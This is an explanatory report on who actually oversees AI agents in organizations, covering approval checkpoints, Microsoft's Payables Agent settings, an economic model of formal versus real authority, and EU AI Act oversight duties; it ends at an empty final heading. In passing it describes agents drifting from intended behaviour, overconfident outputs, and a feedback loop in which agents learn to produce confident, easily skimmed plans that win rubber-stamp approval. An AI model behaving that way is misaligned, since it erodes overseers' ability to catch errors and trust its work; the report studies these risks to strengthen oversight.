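# Who actually oversees AI agents inside organizations

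## What overseeing an agent involves, and who could do it

Human oversight of an AI agent means that people supervise, and can correct or stop, software that acts on an organization's behalf. Companies and public bodies that deploy agents usually promise that a person will approve what the agent does, watch it, or be able to switch it off. But an organization can name such a person without giving them the means to overrule anything. How well that person can oversee the agent depends largely on what they can see and do, and on what other people decided before the work began.

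An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by planning steps and carrying them out with tools such as code, files, email or payment systems. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that there is no agreed definition, but the tools matter most for oversight. An agent with access to the bank account can pay an overdue invoice, while a chatbot can only explain how to pay it. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article on halting such systems, also distinguishes agents from chatbots by their direct access to tools. IMDA separates two properties that affect how much can go wrong: the range of actions open to the agent, which depends on its tools and permissions, and its autonomy, the degree to which it chooses its own steps. Two agents built on the same language model may differ greatly in both, for instance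 if one can only read the ledger and the other can write to it.

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, describe an imaginary mid-sized firm with an accounts-payable agent that its staff call Heath Ledger. When an invoice arrives, the agent extracts the supplier's name, the amount and the due date, and matches the invoice to a purchase order, the firm's record of what it agreed to buy. It then drafts a short approval memo listing any discrepancies, such as a missing order number or a mismatched price. In routine cases it also recommends approval, rejection or a hold, sends the packet to the budget owner, and puts the invoice into the next payment run, all without anyone's agreement. The only step that needs a manager's sign-off is sending the payment.

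An older kind of tool might read an invoice and label it valid or suspicious. The person checking that label has one output to judge, with the invoice beside it, and nothing happens until they act. The manager in the example comes in at the end of a series of steps. By the time the packet arrives, the agent has already selected a purchase order, a supplier record and the discrepancies worth mentioning. If it selected the wrong order, the memo may be coherent but still wrong, and a manager who reads only the memo has no way to catch the error. Some steps have also already taken effect, such as the request for missing documents. Errors can spread further when several agents work together. IMDA gives the example of one agent reporting a false inventory figure, which leads agents downstream to order too much or too little stock.

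### Before, during and after the work

Supervising a chain of actions takes more than judging the last one. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between setting limits beforehand (design time), watching during the work (run time) and reviewing afterwards (inspection time).

The limits on the agent come first, and they may matter most. IMDA advises organizations to give an agent only the tools and data its task requires, to tie it to a written procedure where one exists, and to let no one grant it more permissions than they hold themselves. It also recommends a human checkpoint before irreversible actions such as payments. In the example, the agent can queue a payment but cannot release it, so that limit holds even when nobody is watching.

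A person can oversee an agent during its work in two basic ways. With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve an output or action before it takes effect. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. At the payables firm, the manager is in the loop for releasing money. The staff are on the loop for matching and scheduling only if somebody watches the agent's channel and can interrupt it.

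*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) offers a finer scale, based on the role left to the user. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agent products, adopts its five levels: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An approver hears from the agent only when it gets stuck, reaches a risky state or needs a permission, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* leaves open how to keep approvals from becoming meaningless. An observer, as the *Index* summarizes the level, has no means of involvement, and so has less control than a person on the loop, who must be able to step in. The *Index* also records whether a user gives approval once or for all later actions, and whether they can revoke it. If the manager ticks a box that approves every future invoice from one supplier, the firm has moved that supplier's payments out of the loop, though its written procedure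 may still describe a manager who approves payments.

IMDA calls continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale, and recommends automated alerts for odd behavior alongside human checkpoints.

Review afterwards relies on records. For its payables agent, described below, Microsoft promises a timeline of every step and a separate user identity, so that an auditor can tell the agent's entries from a clerk's. An auditor could use these records to find, for example, that the agent has been matching invoices to the wrong orders since March, but the records cannot reverse a payment, so later review cannot replace the checkpoint before release. IMDA wants organizations to audit the approvals as well as the agent, because people grow tired of alerts and show automation bias, the tendency, despite contrary evidence, to follow an automated recommendation or overlook a problem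 the system missed. The May 2026 update of its framework discussed this bias further and added case studies, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

### Who touches the agent

An overseer is anyone the organization expects to check, correct or stop an AI system, whatever their job title. The manager who releases the money qualifies. Several other people have some power over the same agent, but not all of them are overseers in this sense.

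| Position | What this person can do | What they typically cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Manager who approves | Release, hold or refuse a payment | Change how the agent matches invoices |
| Clerk in accounts payable | Notice a duplicate invoice or a wrong supplier, and report it | Stop the payment, unless the firm's rules allow it |
| Administrator | Set the agent's permissions, the amount above which it must ask, and who may review its work | Tell whether a particular invoice is genuine |
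| Security and operations staff | Revoke the agent's access or shut it off | Spot a wrong payment that looks like ordinary traffic |
| Compliance officer | Demand records, order a review, press for suspension | Catch an error before the money has left |
| Executive | Decide what the firm uses the agent for; set targets for speed and cost | Follow individual cases |
| Vendor | Choose the default permissions and which actions require approval | Know the firm's suppliers and contracts |

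Microsoft's Payables Agent, which is already on sale, shows how much the administrator and the vendor decide in advance. According to the *Payables Agent overview*, it works inside Microsoft's Business Central accounting software, where it watches a mailbox, reads invoices and drafts the entries for them. Unlike Heath Ledger, it does not yet match purchase orders or detect anomalies. The people who work with it are called agent supervisors. Microsoft's *Set up Payables Agent (preview)* explains that supervisors with the "Can configure" checkbox selected may change the mailbox, alter settings and deactivate the agent, while the others can only work on its tasks, reviewing and confirming its steps. Two people with the same title may thus have very different powers, and an outsider would not see the setting that determines them.

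The vendor plays an even larger part in oversight. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* classes creating a new supplier and turning a draft into a purchase invoice as high-risk actions that need human approval. When the agent creates a supplier, the record stays blocked until a person unblocks it, which gives the finance department time to phone the supplier and check the bank details. For invoices, the FAQ calls approval mandatory, but Microsoft's overview says the supervisor reviews the draft "depending on agent configuration settings and the agent's confidence". The overview also marks steps that the preview release requires but that Microsoft intends to make optional later. A firm that adopted the agent because a person reviews each draft would need to check after every update that this is still true.

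### Oversight as a job for several people

There are seven positions around one agent, so it makes little sense to look for a single human in charge. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds its framework on this point. It defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks. Deliberate means that someone has assigned the job and trained people for it. By that standard, a clerk who happens to spot a duplicate invoice is not performing oversight unless the firm has made checking part of the clerk's work.

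The framework separates a task layer, where the AI system and its users do the work, from an oversight layer, where people monitor that work, assess the risk, decide and intervene. The oversight layer has at least three parts. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases and changes the system or the way people use it. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. These are roles, and one person may hold several. The payables manager is in both layers, since they use the agent to get bills paid and also oversee it.

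One of the framework's worked examples is air traffic control, where AI tools predict traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, warn of possible collisions and recommend new flight paths. Front-line controllers, each responsible for a sector of airspace, compare these outputs with radar and with what pilots tell them. They can accept a recommendation, modify it, override it immediately or temporarily disable the function. Their supervisors watch several sectors together and can split an overloaded sector or merge a quiet one with its neighbor. Engineers and developers study which recommendations controllers rejected and why, and compliance staff can suspend an entire system.

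Air traffic controllers can question the machine only if they don't have too many aircraft to handle, and a supervisor is responsible for making sure they don't. The payables firm has no obvious counterpart to that supervisor. Nobody in the table above is responsible for noticing that one manager faces three hundred approvals on the last Friday of the month and sharing them out. Even in air traffic control, Gaube and colleagues write that real-time oversight can fail because of heavy workload or confusion over how the controller and supervisor divide responsibilities. When they applied the same template to hiring, they found a similar danger that neither of two designated overseers would take responsibility.

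These examples illustrate a framework, and nobody measured how often the people in them catch errors. They also come from systems that mostly predict and recommend. A controller still gives the instruction to the pilot, whereas a payables agent carries out most of its steps itself. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that real-time oversight may be infeasible when many agents interact. Oversight would then have to rely more on limits set in advance.

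### Four conditions

Whether a person in any of these positions really oversees the agent depends on their authority, information, skill and time. These overlap with the conditions in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, where Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that an overseer is effective if and only if the overseer has causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation (epistemic access), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The paper treats effectiveness as a matter of degree, so an overseer needs enough of each for the case at hand.

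*Authority* is the right to reject, change or stop what the agent does, and a working means of doing so. It corresponds to causal power. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace where nobody acts on the overseer's decisions. A manager whose "hold" lapses automatically when the payment run starts has only a pseudo-option, and economists would say she has formal authority without real authority.

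Information and skill together make up most of epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues do not list competence as a separate condition, because being competent already means knowing what to do and being able to do it. Gaube and colleagues do separate information from skill, asking first whether the relevant signs are available and then whether people can detect and interpret them. The distinction is useful in practice because the remedies differ. If a manager knows the supplier's usual prices but sees only the agent's memo, she lacks information, and the firm should put the invoice and the order on the screen. A better screen will not help if she has both documents open but lacks the skill to assess them because she has no idea what the goods normally cost. EU law also requires deployers to secure this skill, at least for the overseers of high-risk systems.

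*Time* is the condition most easily overlooked. Sterz and colleagues argue that time pressure undermines the other conditions: a hurried overseer understands less and, in the extreme case, cannot intervene before it is too late. Gaube and colleagues list time among the things that make intervention feasible. Microsoft caps its agent at 500 invoices a day, and a supervisor who spent one minute on each would need more than eight hours. In workshops held by Faas and colleagues, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every one and found the approach ineffective and frustrating. The workshops involved a grading system and a small group of volunteers, so they offer some evidence of how the work feels but little evidence of how many errors an accounts department would miss.

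The two remaining published conditions are self-control and fitting intentions. Overseers may lack self-control because they are exhausted, or because the job is so uneventful that their minds wander. Having enough time helps with exhaustion but may make mind-wandering worse. A person may also have authority, information, skill and time and still not want to intervene. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who must guard against unfairness while also inviting only the best-looking candidates. A payables manager whose targets reward prompt payment faces a similar conflict. Authority, information, skill and time are therefore necessary for oversight but not sufficient. Accountability may make people more attentive, but an overseer who has to file a report after each override, and expects to have no good explanation for overriding, may let the agent's output stand.

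## Why the right to approve can differ from actual control

The manager at the payables firm can refuse any payment. But if she approves every packet without opening the documents behind it, the agent's work determines which bills the firm pays. Economists distinguish *formal authority*, the recognized right to make or veto a decision, from *real authority*, effective control over the outcome, which depends on information and effort as well as on rights. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models how a boss can keep formal authority while a subordinate gains real authority.

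The right to approve can differ from actual control in relationships such as those between boards and managers, supervisors and workers, and thesis advisers and students. The superior can always reverse the subordinate's choice, but has little reason to do so if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same thing. A company director who ignores the annual report until it is finished will usually have to accept it.

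The paper calls the two parties the principal and the agent. This report uses "agent" to mean software, so it calls the principal the overseer and the paper's agent the subordinate, who may be a person or an AI agent.

### A model of the veto

The subordinate looks through several possible courses of action that seem alike at first. In the simplest version of the model, only the overseer's preferred action and the subordinate's preferred action matter. The overseer's preferred action is worth *B* to her. The two actions are the same with probability *a*, so *a* measures how well their preferences match. If they differ, the subordinate's preferred action is worth nothing to the overseer.

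The subordinate finds out which option is which with probability *e*. The overseer chooses how hard to look into the matter herself. Her effort *E* is the probability that she becomes informed, and it costs her *g(E)*, which climbs more and more steeply. If she becomes informed, she picks her own preferred option. If she does not, but the subordinate does, she approves the proposal. If both remain ignorant, nothing happens. Her expected payoff is

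*E·B + (1 − E)·e·a·B − g(E)*

The three terms are the value of deciding for herself, the value of approving what the subordinate proposes, and the cost of her effort. Suppose *B* = 1 and *g(E)* = *E*²/2. A little more effort then gains her 1 − *a·e* per unit, because she would have received *a·e* anyway by approving, and costs her *E* per unit. She raises her effort until the two are equal, at *E* = 1 − *a·e*.

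| | *a* | *e* | Overseer informed (*E*) | Subordinate's choice prevails | Unwanted choices that go through | Overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak subordinate | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 8% | 4% | 16% |
| Strong subordinate | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 86% | 4% | 0.5% |
| Overseer believes *a* is 0.95, but it is 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 86% | 43% | 5% |

The overseer has the same veto in every row. She makes most of the decisions when her subordinate is weak, but when the subordinate is strong, she learns the facts in about one case in ten and approves what she receives in the rest.

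Approving cases without reading them can be efficient. With the strong subordinate, investigating every case would bring the supervisor a value of 1, minus 0.5 for the work of investigating, for a net value of 0.5. Approving everything unread would bring her about 0.90, and checking one case in ten brings about 0.91. A firm that made her read every file would add a lot of work for little improvement in the outcome.

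All of this depends on the overseer having judged *a* correctly. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses the term trust calibration for matching the trust placed in a subordinate to what it can really do. In the last row, her trust is miscalibrated. She checks as little as before, and 43% of all cases now end in a choice she would have rejected. If she had known the true figure, she would have investigated about half the cases, and the share would have been about 23%. Her few checks could reveal her mistake, since half of the proposals she investigates would turn out to be unwanted, when she expected one in twenty. But for that to happen, she has to keep count, and the cases she checks have to resemble the ones she doesn't.

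Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often bosses overrule their subordinates as one way to measure real authority, but they warn that a subordinate who expects a refusal may never make the proposal. A low override rate can also result from either sensible trust or near-total neglect, and we can't tell which without an independent estimate of how often the subordinate is wrong. For example, an overseer who investigates one proposal in ten, with a subordinate who matches her wishes 95% of the time, overrides about 0.5% of proposals. An overseer who investigates one in a hundred, with a subordinate who matches her wishes only half the time, overrides the same share.

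One experiment, described below with the work on job roles and accountability, applies this model to managers.

### When the subordinate is software

The worked example holds *e* fixed. In the original model, *e* falls when the overseer looks into things and decides for herself more often, because the subordinate sees less point in finding anything out. Her ignorance therefore encourages initiative, which gives her a second reason to stay ignorant. Aghion and Tirole even conclude that a firm should always overload its bosses somewhat, since a boss with too many subordinates cannot meddle. They add that a promise to play golf instead would not convince anyone, because she could break it. None of this carries over easily to an AI agent, which does not try less hard after a manager overrules it, so the manager's remaining reason to stay ignorant is the time she saves.

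The meaning of *a* also changes. Economists assume a subordinate with interests of his own, such as perks or a career. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) keeps the vocabulary of delegation but replaces rival interests with misalignment and behavioral drift, meaning that the agent's dispositions may depart from what the overseer set out. A good match may therefore become a poor one within months without anyone intending it. The paper also observes that an employee absorbs a firm's unwritten commitments through training and conversation, and that a manager can ask whether he has understood them. With an AI agent, people have to write those commitments down in advance and inspect the results afterwards.

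Another assumption is that a subordinate who has learned nothing will admit it and recommend doing nothing. Tomašev and colleagues note that current AI models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong. An overseer who approves recommendations without reading them will then approve guesses along with findings, and a memo based on a guess may look the same as one based on a finding.

The most consequential assumption is that an unwanted choice does no harm. Aghion and Tirole acknowledge that their result on blind approval depends on it. Suppose instead that each unwanted choice causes the overseer a loss *L*. Approving an informed proposal unread is then worthwhile only if *a·B* exceeds (1 − *a*)·*L*. With *a* at 0.95 and *B* at 1, the limit is *L* = 19. Paying a genuine invoice on time might save the firm a small late fee, while paying a forged one loses the whole sum, so the loss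 could easily be more than 19 times the benefit. An uninformed overseer should then refuse or, as in an example from the paper, withhold approval until the subordinate supplies verifiable evidence that rules out the harmful option. The payables manager could likewise require proof that the supplier's bank details have not changed, without examining the rest of the packet.

Aghion and Tirole also consider a subordinate who starts work without permission while the boss keeps the right to stop it at a cost. The boss then steps in only when the loss from letting the work continue exceeds the cost of reversing it. This closely resembles human-on-the-loop oversight, and it works badly for payments that nobody can reverse.

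Even an attentive overseer works from what the agent shows her. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) applies the theory to AI systems that advise managers. Park argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs between them can acquire real authority, even though the managers keep the final sign-off. The payables manager who sees one purchase order and one recommendation can say no, but she may not learn that there was a better match.

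### What the hours allow

The term *g(E)* represents the attention that reviewing takes, which is limited by working hours. A reviewer who spends six hours a day on approvals and needs three minutes per case can cover 120 cases. If 600 arrive, she has 36 seconds for each. If she still took three minutes per case, 480 would go unread, and her *E* could not exceed 0.2, however poor the agent. She would want *E* at 0.8 for the weak subordinate in the first row, so this limit would raise the share of cases in which the subordinate's choice prevails from 8% to 32%. Giving all 600 cases three minutes each would take 30 hours a day, or five reviewers.

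The model gives a similar result for a boss with several subordinates. If her cost depends on her total effort, the quadratic example gives a probability of *E* = (1 − *a·e*)/*m* for each of *m* identical subordinates. Five weak subordinates would get 0.16 each, while one alone would get 0.8. Tomašev and colleagues call it crucial to establish how many AI agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. They expect the number to vary with the task and give no figure.

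Deadlines have the same effect as volume. In a version of the model where the overseer can start investigating only once a proposal arrives, each day she spends investigating is a day of lost profit. The shorter the useful life of the decision, the sooner she stops and signs, and if *a* is high enough she signs at once. An agent that drafts its packets an hour before the payment run puts the manager in this position, even if the firm's policy gives her unlimited power to refuse.

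Aghion and Tirole thus explain nearly automatic approval as a reasonable response to scarce time. If they are right, a firm that wants more control can get it by adding reviewers, sending them fewer cases or giving them better evidence. Several sociological accounts attribute the problem to other causes, and some imply that adding reviewers would change little.

### Designers and front-line staff

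*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces the history of the Dutch office that awards student grants. Its officers once had great latitude. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. If the head of the department saw a student arrive by car, he could conclude that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. The office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print decisions. Automating one step forced the office to standardize the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officers could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. They remained formally responsible for assessing each application, but in practice they pressed a button to accept. After a new law in 1986, form processors replaced them,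 and a person assessed a case only if the student objected.

Bovens and Zouridis argue that the officials' discretion passed to the people who turned the law into software. System designers and legal staff choose the definitions, settle the vague terms and decide which databases to connect. For example, an administrative court rejected their interpretation of the rules on students' travel expenses. One advantage of the shift is that incidental details, such as whether an applicant came by car, no longer sway the decision. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research on comparable agencies in which decisions became legally sounder with the support of expert systems. But a mistaken definition affects every applicant, not just those handled by one official.

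The argument is explicitly limited to large offices that process thousands of cases under detailed if-then rules, and it leaves open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) later used the same terms to describe organizations that apply data science to their resources and interventions. The Dutch systems also executed written rules that a court could read and reject, whereas an AI agent's behavior comes partly from training that the deployer never sees.

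Park extends the point to the companies that supply the models. Vendors fix a model's values in training, organizations configure prompts and workflows, and users ask questions and apply their own judgment. An organization can change its prompts and workflows but cannot undo the vendor's training. To test this, Park gave models 20 two-option scenarios in which either choice was defensible, then added contextual pressure, such as a crisis or strong competition, to see whether they would reverse their recommendation. Vendors use alignment training to steer a model toward values such as honesty and harm avoidance. An open-weight model was much less able to change its recommendation after this training than before it. Leading commercial models were about as rigid or more so, though the evidence there is indirect because only the vendor can test the earlier version. The study tested advice rather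 than agents at work, but the results suggest that an organization may have less real authority over an agent than the available settings would lead it to believe.

An older tradition, which includes Michael Lipsky's work from 1980, holds that the officials who meet the public make policy through their decisions, their routines and the methods they invent to cope with uncertainty and pressure. Bovens and Zouridis quote Lipsky on this point, and Hupe (2013), in *Dimensions of Discretion*, likewise writes that public policies get their final form at street level. Applied to AI agents, this tradition implies that staff will find workarounds, and the field studies of hospitals, police forces and offices provide evidence of them. A clerk who distrusts the agent's matching might pay an urgent supplier by hand, or split an invoice so that each half falls below the amount that triggers a hold. Bovens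 and Zouridis would expect this to fade as the clerks disappear. In a firm that keeps its clerks and adds an agent, both kinds of discretion may coexist, and the official log would record neither well.

### Approval as ceremony

The discussion so far has assumed that the organization wants its checks to work. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argues that many formal structures exist for another reason. An organization gains legitimacy and resources by adopting the offices and procedures that laws, professions and public opinion expect, whether or not they help with the work. Since the procedures often get in the way of the work, the organization lets a gap open between official procedure and what its members do. This gap is called *decoupling*.

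A decoupled organization has good reason to avoid examining itself closely, because it might uncover something that damages its standing. In Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals treat patients but try to ignore data on how many they cure, and schools play down measures of achievement. Inspections continue, but as ceremony. Colleagues and outsiders assume that everyone is doing their job properly, which Meyer and Rowan call the logic of confidence. They do not accuse anyone of fraud. Committed staff often make things work informally behind the official procedure, and Meyer and Rowan take no position on whether the arrangement does more harm than good.

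A named human approver is the kind of structure this theory describes, since regulators, customers and insurers can all ask whether one exists. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) offers a way to recognize ceremonial approval in AI-assisted research. It treats approval as substantive only if the approver can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually override or escalate a recommendation. An organization might satisfy an outside auditor without meeting any of these conditions if the auditor asks only for the approver's name and the date.

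Meyer and Rowan expect decoupling to be strongest where outputs are hard to appraise and survival depends on looking proper, and weakest where customers can easily judge the product. By that reasoning, decoupling is more likely with an agent that screens job applicants than in a payables department, because unpaid suppliers will complain, but the firm never sees how the applicants it rejected would have performed.

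Meyer and Rowan's theory and the economic model both predict that people will approve almost everything. But under the economic model, an overseer will override the agent more often when she has more time and the agent performs poorly. Under Meyer and Rowan's theory, the organization shows little interest in whether she does. It carefully records that approval took place but keeps few records of the errors that overseers missed.

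### Blame without control

After a failure, the person who gave approval can become what Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls a *moral crumple zone*, someone who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

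Elish's fullest case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers reported human error, and the presidential commission wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. The commission also described systemic problems at the plant. Managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters that clogged that night, and had told workers to take shortcuts when testing valves. Elish objects that the public account went no further than the operators' mistakes, though she does not deny that they made the accident worse.

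Elish also finds this pattern in the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, and applies it to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver's job was to watch an automated system and take over in an emergency, and when Elish wrote, the driver faced possible manslaughter charges. The payables manager has a similar job. If a forged invoice goes through, the log will record that the manager released the payment, but it may not record who set the threshold or bought the software.

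Aghion and Tirole report a growing view among legal specialists that liability should take account of real authority, so that a director or parent company involved in few activities bears more liability than one involved in many. By that standard, a manager with 36 seconds per case would carry less of the blame, and whoever set her workload would presumably carry more. Elish predicts the reverse, based on a few famous accidents and their press coverage. This evidence shows that the pattern occurs, but not how often.

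### Skill that fades

The remaining explanation is that overseers lose skill over time. Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial process control, where an automatic system runs the plant and a person watches it, ready to take over. An experienced operator can move the output smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. But physical skills deteriorate without use, and an operator who only watches rarely uses them, so in an emergency the firm relies on skills that have deteriorated because of its own automation.

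*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this argument to AI agents and summarizes it as "oversight degrades the overseer". A person who approves an agent's work has fewer occasions to search for evidence or do the task from scratch, and someone who learned the job alongside the agent may never have acquired the skill. The economic model can represent this as an increase in the effort that checking takes. If checking becomes twice as laborious, so that *g(E)* = *E*², the overseer halves her effort, even though her rights and hours are unchanged.

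Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate systems on signals from users, including approvals. Tired overseers approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim, and if developers count those approvals as successes, later versions may produce more such plans. Both *a* and the override rate would then fall.

The paper is a position paper with no experiment of its own. Much of the research it cites concerns chatbots and earlier automation, and the loop is a possibility that none of that research has measured. One cited study of agents found that experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Lack of time could explain these shortcuts as easily as lost skill.

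Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorize while a multi-step plan unfolds. This is a good reason to expect a heavier mental load, but it does not show that the load wears down skill, or how quickly. They propose ways to find out, such as tracking whether review time falls while approvals hold steady, and planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. They concede that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the data for other purposes.

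### What each account predicts

Several of these accounts could be true of the same firm, but they differ on what an outsider should find. The override rate alone will rarely show which ones apply, because most of them are compatible with a low rate. It is more informative to change one thing, such as how much time the reviewer has, the agent's settings or the length of service, and see whether the decisions change.

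| Account | Where control lies | What one would observe | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aghion and Tirole: scarce attention | With whoever is informed | Less checking as volume, urgency and trust rise; more overrides of a poor agent when reviewers get more time | Extra time and better evidence leave overrides of a poor agent unchanged |
| Bovens and Zouridis: discretion moves to designers | With those who write the rules and settings, including vendors | Outcomes shift for all cases at once after a change of settings, and differ little from one reviewer to another | Similar cases end differently depending on who reviews them |
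| Lipsky: front-line discretion | With the staff who handle the cases | Manual side routes, altered inputs, and practice that differs between offices using the same system | Staff follow the system even where it hampers their work and they could avoid it |
| Meyer and Rowan: ceremonial oversight | Largely outside the official procedure | Similar approval procedures across firms with different practices; records of sign-off but not of missed errors, above all where outputs are hard to judge | Firms measure what their reviewers miss and act on the results |
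| Elish: moral crumple zone | Largely with designers and managers, while blame falls on the nearest operator | After an accident, reports name the approver and pass over workload, interface and settings | Blame follows control, reaching vendors, administrators or executives |
| Bainbridge; Mitchell and colleagues: loss of skill | Increasingly with the system, as the overseer's ability declines | The same people catch fewer planted errors after months of supervising, and regular unassisted work slows the decline | Detection holds steady or improves with length of service |

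## What laws, company policies and surveys say about who oversees

Laws, company policies and surveys are good evidence of who has formal authority to oversee an AI system, but poor evidence of who has real authority. A firm can name a competent overseer in its policy and then send her 600 cases a day, more than she can properly review. Data-protection law is a partial exception, because European judges have examined whether the named person actually did anything.

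### What the AI Act asks of providers and deployers

The EU's AI Act divides oversight duties between the provider, which builds a system, and the deployer, which uses it. These duties cover only "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes AI for hiring and credit scoring.

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider may build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor its operation and interpret its output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

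Under the EU AI Act, deployers choose who oversees a system. Article 26(2), according to the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. Article 26(3) otherwise leaves them free to organize their own staff. The Act therefore does not specify whether the overseer should be a manager, a clerk or a contractor, or whether an administrator who sets an agent's thresholds counts as an overseer.

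The two articles cover three of the four conditions for real oversight fairly well.

| Condition | What the provider must make possible | What the deployer must secure |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Overriding, reversing or ignoring an output; stopping the system | Overseers with the necessary authority |
| Information | Monitoring the system, spotting anomalies, interpreting its output | Monitoring according to the instructions; keeping logs |
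| Skill | Understanding the system's limits; awareness of automation bias | Competence and training |
| Time | Nothing explicit | Nothing explicit, unless "necessary support" includes it |

A lawyer could argue that an overseer with 36 seconds per case lacks the necessary support, but the Act sets no maximum caseload. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act explicitly gives only the provider a duty to make overseers aware of automation bias, although psychologists have traced the bias partly to workload and the working environment, which the deployer controls. They think it plausible to read a similar duty for deployers into Article 26. They also see a considerable risk that providers will simply give notice of the bias and treat their duty as met. An on-screen warning that people tend to trust software too much would do little to help a manager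 who has 500 invoices left to approve.

Article 14 goes further for remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd against a list. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Separate checks keep the second person from trusting the first, although both may still trust the software. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate, even though a false match in those fields can lead to an arrest or a deportation. Article 26 still bars police from making a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on the output of a system that identifies people after the event.

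### When the duties apply, and to which agents

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Those for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as education and employment, were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Cooley notes that this regulation took effect on 27 July. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

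Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the harmonized standards, which covers quality management at companies that provide AI systems. Deployers still have little guidance on how much training is "necessary". The amendments also relaxed a wider duty. Organizations previously had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff and must now support its development, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

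Many agents will stay outside the high-risk rules even after 2028. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. Annex III covers an agent that ranks job applicants but probably not one that pays invoices. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that classification depends on how a firm deploys a system, so a general office agent could become high-risk when personnel staff start using it to sort job applications. Laux and Ruschemeier cite a Commission estimate that 5 to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

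Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that Article 14 suits agents even where it applies. An automatic shutdown works only if someone can specify in advance which events should trigger it, and an agent in an unfamiliar situation may do harm that nobody anticipated. Returning an agent to a safe state is possible only if such a state exists. If a recruitment agent has already sent 200 rejections, for example, stopping it does not recall them.

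They also argue, more debatably, that providers must specify oversight measures but deployers need not implement them. But Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use. It also lets them organize their resources "for the purpose of implementing" the provider's oversight measures, which seems to assume that they will implement them. Still, the duty is vague enough that a deployer could satisfy it by doing very little.

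### How anyone would check

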